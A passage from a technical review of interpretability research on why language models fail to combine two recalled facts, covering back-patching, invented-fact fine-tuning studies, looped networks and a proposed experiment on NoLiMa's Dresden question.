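Back-patching recovered only 13 per cent of failed questions here, on average. The researchers fixed the layers beforehand, moving vectors from layers 6–16 to layers 1–11 in two LLaVA models and using a later range in the third. Copying the text model's early MLP outputs into random positions recovered 16 per cent, and copying them into selected positions recovered 35 per cent. The result for selected positions supports the view that the LLaVA models miss an early stage of recall, although the researchers chose the positions that most favoured the text model's answer, which was correct for all the questions in this test. Back-patching's low rate suggests that Biran and colleagues' higher rates depend a good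 deal on choosing layers for each question, but a vector from a picture may also be harder for early layers to use than one from text.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) raised accuracy on several visual tasks by back-patching image tokens, after searching for the best source and destination layers. The researchers also back-patched text versions of the prompts to check whether extra computation alone explained the gain. Biran and colleagues' results need the same check, because a second pass through ten layers could help even if the first hop didn't finish late.

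### Other explanations for the failures

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used questions that put the name first, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The tokens of "Mozart" can't attend to the later word "mother", so the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, forms at "mother", in high layers. In 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B favoured the right answer in 52.3 per cent of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4 per cent. When it failed, it had drawn more heavily on the high layers at "mother". Information from those layers reached the end of the prompt around layer 28 of 32, where it could still activate some knowledge about the second hop, but it raised the probability of the mother more than that of her husband. Yu and colleagues agree only partly with the timing explanation, because the late bridge entity also competes with the answer.

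They then added a small trained component that lets layer 6 attend to vectors from later layers. The component raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Biran and colleagues' dataset from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent. Unlike back-patching, it uses the same layer for every question, so nobody picks the layer after seeing the answer. Some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the strict sequence. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops and recorded the layers at which the first bridge entity appeared at the subject and the answer appeared at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1 for two-hop questions. The averages were 4.1 and 4.6 for three-hop questions, and 5.6 and 4.2 for four-hop questions, where the answer tended to become readable first.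 They suggest that early layers recall many related items at once, guided by the wording so far, and that later attention picks out the relevant one. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening a recall that was too weak in the early layers.

Liu and colleagues see no inversion in two-hop questions, so the evidence doesn't overturn the order that Biran and colleagues found. In GPT-J, the other model Liu and colleagues tested, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, even with four hops. An answer that is readable early might also be a guess from the question's wording, and disturbing this early signal had much less effect in Llama than in the weaker GPT-J. But Liu and colleagues' result shows that a model needn't use a separate block of layers for each hop.

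Csordás and colleagues also question the sequence, having found no sign that questions with more hops used deeper layers in Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) that the measure behind this result averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and they tested only single-token answers. Each of their prompts contained a chain of family relations and a question about how two people are related, so the facts were in the context. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited, but found clearer evidence after fine-tuning models on the task.

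Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner test of whether later layers lack the necessary facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on invented facts. It formed the bridge entity by layer 5 but failed whenever it had learned the second fact only in isolation. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer, and the upper layers had learned only to turn it into output. This supports one half of the timing explanation, that later layers can't use the second fact, but the first hop didn't finish unusually late. When the researchers made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, giving the second pass the same knowledge as the first, the network succeeded on the questions it had failed.

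Other work on such looped networks supports this. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that reusing layers lets a network combine facts that an ordinary transformer can't. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes the first pass as recovering the bridge entity and the next as querying the same memory again, but it also notes that earlier looped designs generalise imperfectly. In ordinary transformers trained on four-hop questions, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that the network looks up one bridge entity after another in successive layers, so each hop requires more layers.

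### When the key or query comes too early

Applying this limit to the search for a passage is an inference, because the tasks differ. In Biran and colleagues' questions, the model recalls both hops and answers with the result. In NoLiMa, the text states where Yuki lives, and the model only has to use what it recalls to direct attention to that sentence. The limit still applies, because an attention head can match only on what earlier layers have produced.

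For the Saxony question, the reading-time account requires the model to get from the opera house to Dresden and from Dresden to Saxony at the landmark's tokens. The question-time account requires the reverse expansion, from Saxony to its cities and from those cities to their buildings, at the question's tokens. In the following invented example, each comes too late for a head in layer 16:

| Layers | Landmark's tokens, reading-time account | Question's tokens, question-time account |
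|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The model assembles the building's name | The model identifies Saxony as a place |
| 6–12 | It recalls Dresden | It recalls Saxony's cities, including Dresden |
| 13–15 | Saxony is still missing | The opera house is still missing |
| 16 | The key contains the opera house and Dresden | The query contains Saxony and its cities |
| 17–20 | It recalls Saxony, too late for this head | It recalls the opera house, too late for this head |

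If the last step finished by layer 15, either search could work. The one-hop question about Dresden would succeed in the left column if the first recall finished in time, and in the right column if a direct recall of Dresden's buildings did. The Saxony question could also succeed if the steps in both columns happened together, because the key and the query would each contain Dresden. The passage would then supply one hop and the question the other, so neither account would be right on its own.

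The deadline is looser on the matching account because only the opera house's name and the word "Saxony" have to be ready. It is also looser on the other two accounts if the model has learned a direct association between the opera house and Saxony, or if it recalls Saxony early as one of many related items, as Liu and colleagues' results would suggest.

How strict the limit is depends on which heads do the searching. The heads that write the name in Qwen3-8B are mostly in layers 29 to 34 of 36, and if they also search for the landmark, recall at layer 20 is early enough. But Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens make little use of what the second half of the network adds to earlier ones. Late recall is therefore a greater risk for the landmark's keys than for the query at the end of the prompt, which can use everything computed at its own position in the layers below the searching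 head. Extra words in the question don't relax the limit, because a token's vector at one layer can draw only on lower layers of the tokens before it. Writing out "Dresden" does relax it, because the new token starts again at layer 1.

A first hop that finishes too late can't fully explain NoLiMa's low two-hop scores. Llama 3.3 70B answers nearly all two-hop questions in short texts but only about a quarter at 32,000 tokens, with the same 80 layers in both cases. If the landmark's key includes Saxony at an early enough layer in a short text, there is no obvious reason it would take more layers in a long one. Timing could still contribute if partial or weak recall produces an attention score that is high enough among 1,000 tokens but not among 32,000.

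### A test at the landmark

Back-patching could show whether late recall weakens the landmark's key. An experimenter would choose Saxony questions that a model fails in a long text, even though it knows which state the opera house is in and can answer the direct question about who lives next to the opera house. While the model reads the passage, they would save the vectors at the landmark's tokens after a layer where Saxony is readable, say layer 20. In a second run, they would insert these vectors at layer 8, let the model finish reading, and then ask the question.

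If the reading-time account is right and recall was late, the searching heads should now attend more to the landmark and the model should answer Yuki more often. If the question-time account is right, a key with Saxony in it shouldn't help, because the query is for particular buildings. If the model didn't improve, the result would be harder to interpret, because the early layers might not be able to use a vector from layer 20, as may have happened with the LLaVA models.

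An improvement would need controls too. In NoLiMa's default word order, the landmark's tokens also carry the name "Yuki", and back-patching could strengthen that name instead of the link to Saxony. To separate the two, the experimenter could transfer only the keys from the back-patched run and leave the values unchanged. They should choose the layers on one set of needles and test them on another, which avoids the problem with Biran and colleagues' repair rates. They could also back-patch landmarks outside Saxony, which should not then receive more attention from a question about Saxony.

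The same procedure at the question's tokens would test the question-time account less cleanly. By layer 20, the vectors at those tokens may represent the opera house only because an earlier head copied that information from the passage. To rule this out, the experimenter could instead insert vectors saved from a run on the question without the passage.

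## Combining two facts learned separately

A model can finish the first hop in time and still fail a two-hop question if the second lookup can't use the bridge entity in the form the first one produces. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) propose this explanation in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, after experiments with invented facts. They avoided questions about real people because the model's training data might already contain the answers. The first version of the study was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, but the latest version concludes that models can combine facts, though only in some conditions.

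### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each fact, with the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both a direct answer and an answer in which Hay's name comes first. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested whether the models could combine them.

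All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the spouse's name before the city. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy can hide partial success, so the researchers also measured the loss of the two open-weight models. It was nearly the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled among the questions, which means the models did not favour the right city.

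The researchers then tested whether the order of storage explained the failure. They trained the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and the middle layers on the birthplaces, so that the first lookup could finish before the second began. The loss fell a little but stayed close to chance. If order were the only problem, they argue, ordinary training should have produced about 50 per cent accuracy, since randomly placed facts would be in the right order half the time. This is evidence that late recall is not the whole explanation, at least for newly taught facts, although the staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts.

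In another experiment, they added a training objective at layer 10. It pushed the vector at the end of the phrase describing the spouse either to predict "Hay" or to resemble the input vector for "Hay". Direct answers did not improve, but the models learned to produce these vectors only for the pairs in the training questions. On the test questions, the cosine similarity to the right input vector was about 0.2, close to chance. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a bridge entity in the right form would have helped.

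### Facts that appear together, and a familiar second fact

Direct answers improved when the researchers changed where the two facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Direct answers to two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt with ten other pairs | Above chance |
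| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20 per cent correct |

The result for shared documents may not reflect reasoning. When "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text, training can link them directly, without going through Hay. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, and dropped to chance with ten couples. In the comments on a post with the same title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a reader points out that a model could beat chance just by naming any city from the right document. The researchers reply that they sympathize with the view that success in this condition doesn't count as true reasoning.

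The last condition is stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for the release year of her favourite language. No earlier text could have contained the answer, and her name and the year never appeared together in fine-tuning. Llama could recall more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the familiar ones. If all its correct answers came from questions where it could recall both facts, it combined them about three times in ten. The model can therefore combine separately learned facts, but not reliably, and results varied widely between kinds of question.

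### The output of one lookup as the input to another

Balesni and colleagues attribute the failures to the two roles of the bridge entity. While learning that Russ is married to Hay, the model learns to produce, at the end of the sentence, a vector that makes "Hay" the likely next token. While learning where Hay was born, it learns to look up a city from the token "Hay". To answer a two-hop question directly, the model must look up the city from the vector instead of the token. Writing out "Hay" avoids the problem because the name re-enters the network as a token, as it did in training.

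The researchers call this hypothesis speculation, and it doesn't explain their own results with familiar facts. The model sometimes succeeds with those, even though "Scala" also has to be the output of one lookup and the input to another. When a reader of the post asks why the mismatch would affect only invented facts, the researchers say they have no good explanation. They suggest that an entity may need to occur in many facts, in both roles, before the two forms match.

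Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the mismatch with a GPT-2 model they trained on artificial facts. They took the vector that the first hop produced and used it in place of the bridge entity's token in the second fact. The model could not produce the answer. They then added training examples in which the input and output are the same entity. With these examples, the model could answer two-hop questions that it had never trained on.

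This could be why familiar entities behave differently. Ordinary text gives a model a lot of practice repeating names, so pretraining may already align the two forms for real entities but not for a newly invented Hay. However, Lin, Chen and Xu's analysis suggests that the extra examples taught their model a direct association between the first entity and the answer rather than two-step reasoning. They saw signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models fine-tuned on single facts. Given a prompt that mentions a novel and a city of birth but leaves out the author, the models assigned more probability to the author's birthplace than before fine-tuning.

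### Why the second fact is the difficult one

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zhang and colleagues, examines the mismatch in more detail, using an eight-layer network. The training data contained 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, all written in arbitrary symbols, and the network learned each fact on its own. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of the facts. The other 2,000 facts never appeared in a two-hop question during training. The table shows the percentage of new questions that the ordinary network and the looped version with shared weights answered correctly.

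| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | 100 | 100 |
| Learned only singly | Used in two-hop training | Over 80 | 97 |
| Used in two-hop training | Learned only singly | Almost 0 | 97 |
| Learned only singly | Learned only singly | Almost 0 | 84 |

An appendix gives lower scores for the looped network, about 80 per cent when only the first fact was learned in isolation and 60 per cent when both were. In both sets of figures, the ordinary network can still combine the facts if the first was learned in isolation, but not if the second was.

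The bridge entity formed at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer then rose at the second relation's token. The researchers replaced the layer-5 vector with one from a different single fact about the same entity. Early in training, the network usually answered incorrectly after this swap, but later in training it still answered correctly. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was using the vector.

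The timing of this change helps to explain why an unpractised first fact causes little trouble. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable first, as accuracy rose on questions that combine two practised facts. Vectors from unpractised facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions that begin with an unpractised fact. By then, an unpractised first fact produced much the same vector for the bridge entity as any other fact, and the upper layers could continue from that vector.

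When the researchers blocked the relation's attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the network still answered single-fact questions well, because the lower layers had already found the answer. Blocking the second relation's attention to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. The second lookup therefore depends on layers that aren't used to look up single facts, so learning a fact on its own doesn't teach those layers to use it.

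In the ordinary network, the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 also differed in form from the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input token, with a cosine similarity of about zero. In the looped network the similarity was 0.81. This difference fits the hypothesis of Balesni and colleagues, but the looped design changes both the form of the vector and the facts available to the upper layers, so its success doesn't show which change was responsible.

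Another remedy does not change the architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, supplied as pairs of internal vectors instead of tokens. The training included no two-hop questions about these facts, yet accuracy on the previously failed questions rose substantially. This is the best causal evidence in the study, because the network had already learned the facts and only had to learn them in a form that the upper layers receive. In a variant, they fed ordinary input vectors into the upper four layers during training. Accuracy then reached nearly 100 per cent when only the second fact was unpractised, but fell to about 6 per cent when only the first was. Written-out reasoning still does better than the looped network. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, it scored nearly perfectly on questions that combine two unpractised facts.

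### From a small network to a pretrained model

The asymmetry fits Balesni and colleagues' results with Llama. A new fact about Nadia resembles an unpractised first fact, while Scala's release year is a second fact that pretraining may have made usable in many contexts. When both facts are invented, both are unpractised, and models in both studies fail to combine them. If the comparison holds, models should also fail when the first fact is familiar and the second is invented, but Balesni and colleagues did not test that order.

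Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same failure in natural language. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When a person never appeared in combined facts during training, the models reached 97 per cent accuracy on single facts but only about 1 per cent on two-hop questions. Accuracy on new two-hop questions was as high as 76 per cent for people who did appear in combined facts. The researchers conclude that models need this exposure to combine facts about a person. However, the models failed on questions where neither fact had been practised in combination, so the result doesn't rule out combining an unpractised fact with a practised one.

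*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a related conclusion from how much information networks of different sizes can store. Its results suggest that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the intermediate step. A second copy would make sense if the two hops use different layers.

These small networks show that a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them, but not how often the same mismatch occurs in large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues' facts form a random graph, in which one fact doesn't help predict another, whereas real landmarks, cities and states occur together in text. Pretrained models also often have several sets of layers that can recall the same fact. The looped network did generalise on facts from Wikidata, with 79 per cent accuracy when only the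 second fact was unpractised, but it too was a small model that the researchers trained for the purpose. Back-patching corrects many failures in pretrained models, so their early layers can at least sometimes use vectors from later ones.

### What this means for finding Yuki

The failure with two invented facts is weak evidence about the Dresden question, where Yuki's address is new but appears in the context, and the opera house's city is a familiar fact in the weights. The closest condition in Balesni and colleagues' study joins an invented fact to a natural one. The Dresden question is easier in one respect, because the model can attend to the new fact instead of recalling it. The model can also read new facts in the prompt condition, but there both facts are in the text. Llama 3.3 70B's near-perfect NoLiMa scores in short texts confirm that a pretrained model can join a fact in the context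 to one in its weights.

The questions also run in opposite directions, since Balesni and colleagues start from a person and ask for a property, while a NoLiMa question gives the city and the answer is the person. This matters most for the question-time account, in which the model has to get from Dresden to the opera house. Models often learn that A is B without learning that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues ordered the facts in their shared documents to avoid it.

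On the reading-time account, the one-hop question requires only one factual lookup, from the opera house to Dresden. The result has to match the question but doesn't have to start a second lookup. Dresden is the output of recall at the landmark but an input token in the question, so the two vectors may differ considerably. The head can still match them because it has separate weights for queries and keys, but those weights have to map both forms to similar directions. A head that does this for the written word "Dresden" may not do it for a recalled Dresden. For the Saxony question, the original mismatch can matter as well, since the recalled Dresden may have to start another lookup.

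A head's key weights are also limited because, apart from normalisation, the key is a linear function of the residual stream. It can expose the city only if the city is linearly readable there. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show that a model's ability to recall a fact doesn't guarantee this. They replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary words, so that every European place goes with "crab" and every Asian one with "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on the others. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

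Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, at the last token of the name. Within each model, the probe's accuracy across 70 relations correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the names occur in training text, and the size of the relation. The study concerns what a model can learn from further training, so it isn't direct evidence about attention. But it means a model's correct answer to "Which city is the Semper Opera House in?" is weak evidence that a key at the landmark can encode Dresden.

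An experimenter could check how the model represents the recalled city by comparing keys within the heads that search the text. They would find the directions that distinguish cities when the passage names them, then test whether the keys at landmarks vary along the same directions. If the key at a Dresden landmark has the same signal as the key for the word "Dresden" but weaker, recall is probably incomplete. If a probe can read Dresden in the residual stream but the key has no Dresden signal along those directions, the model has recalled the city in a form that these heads don't use.
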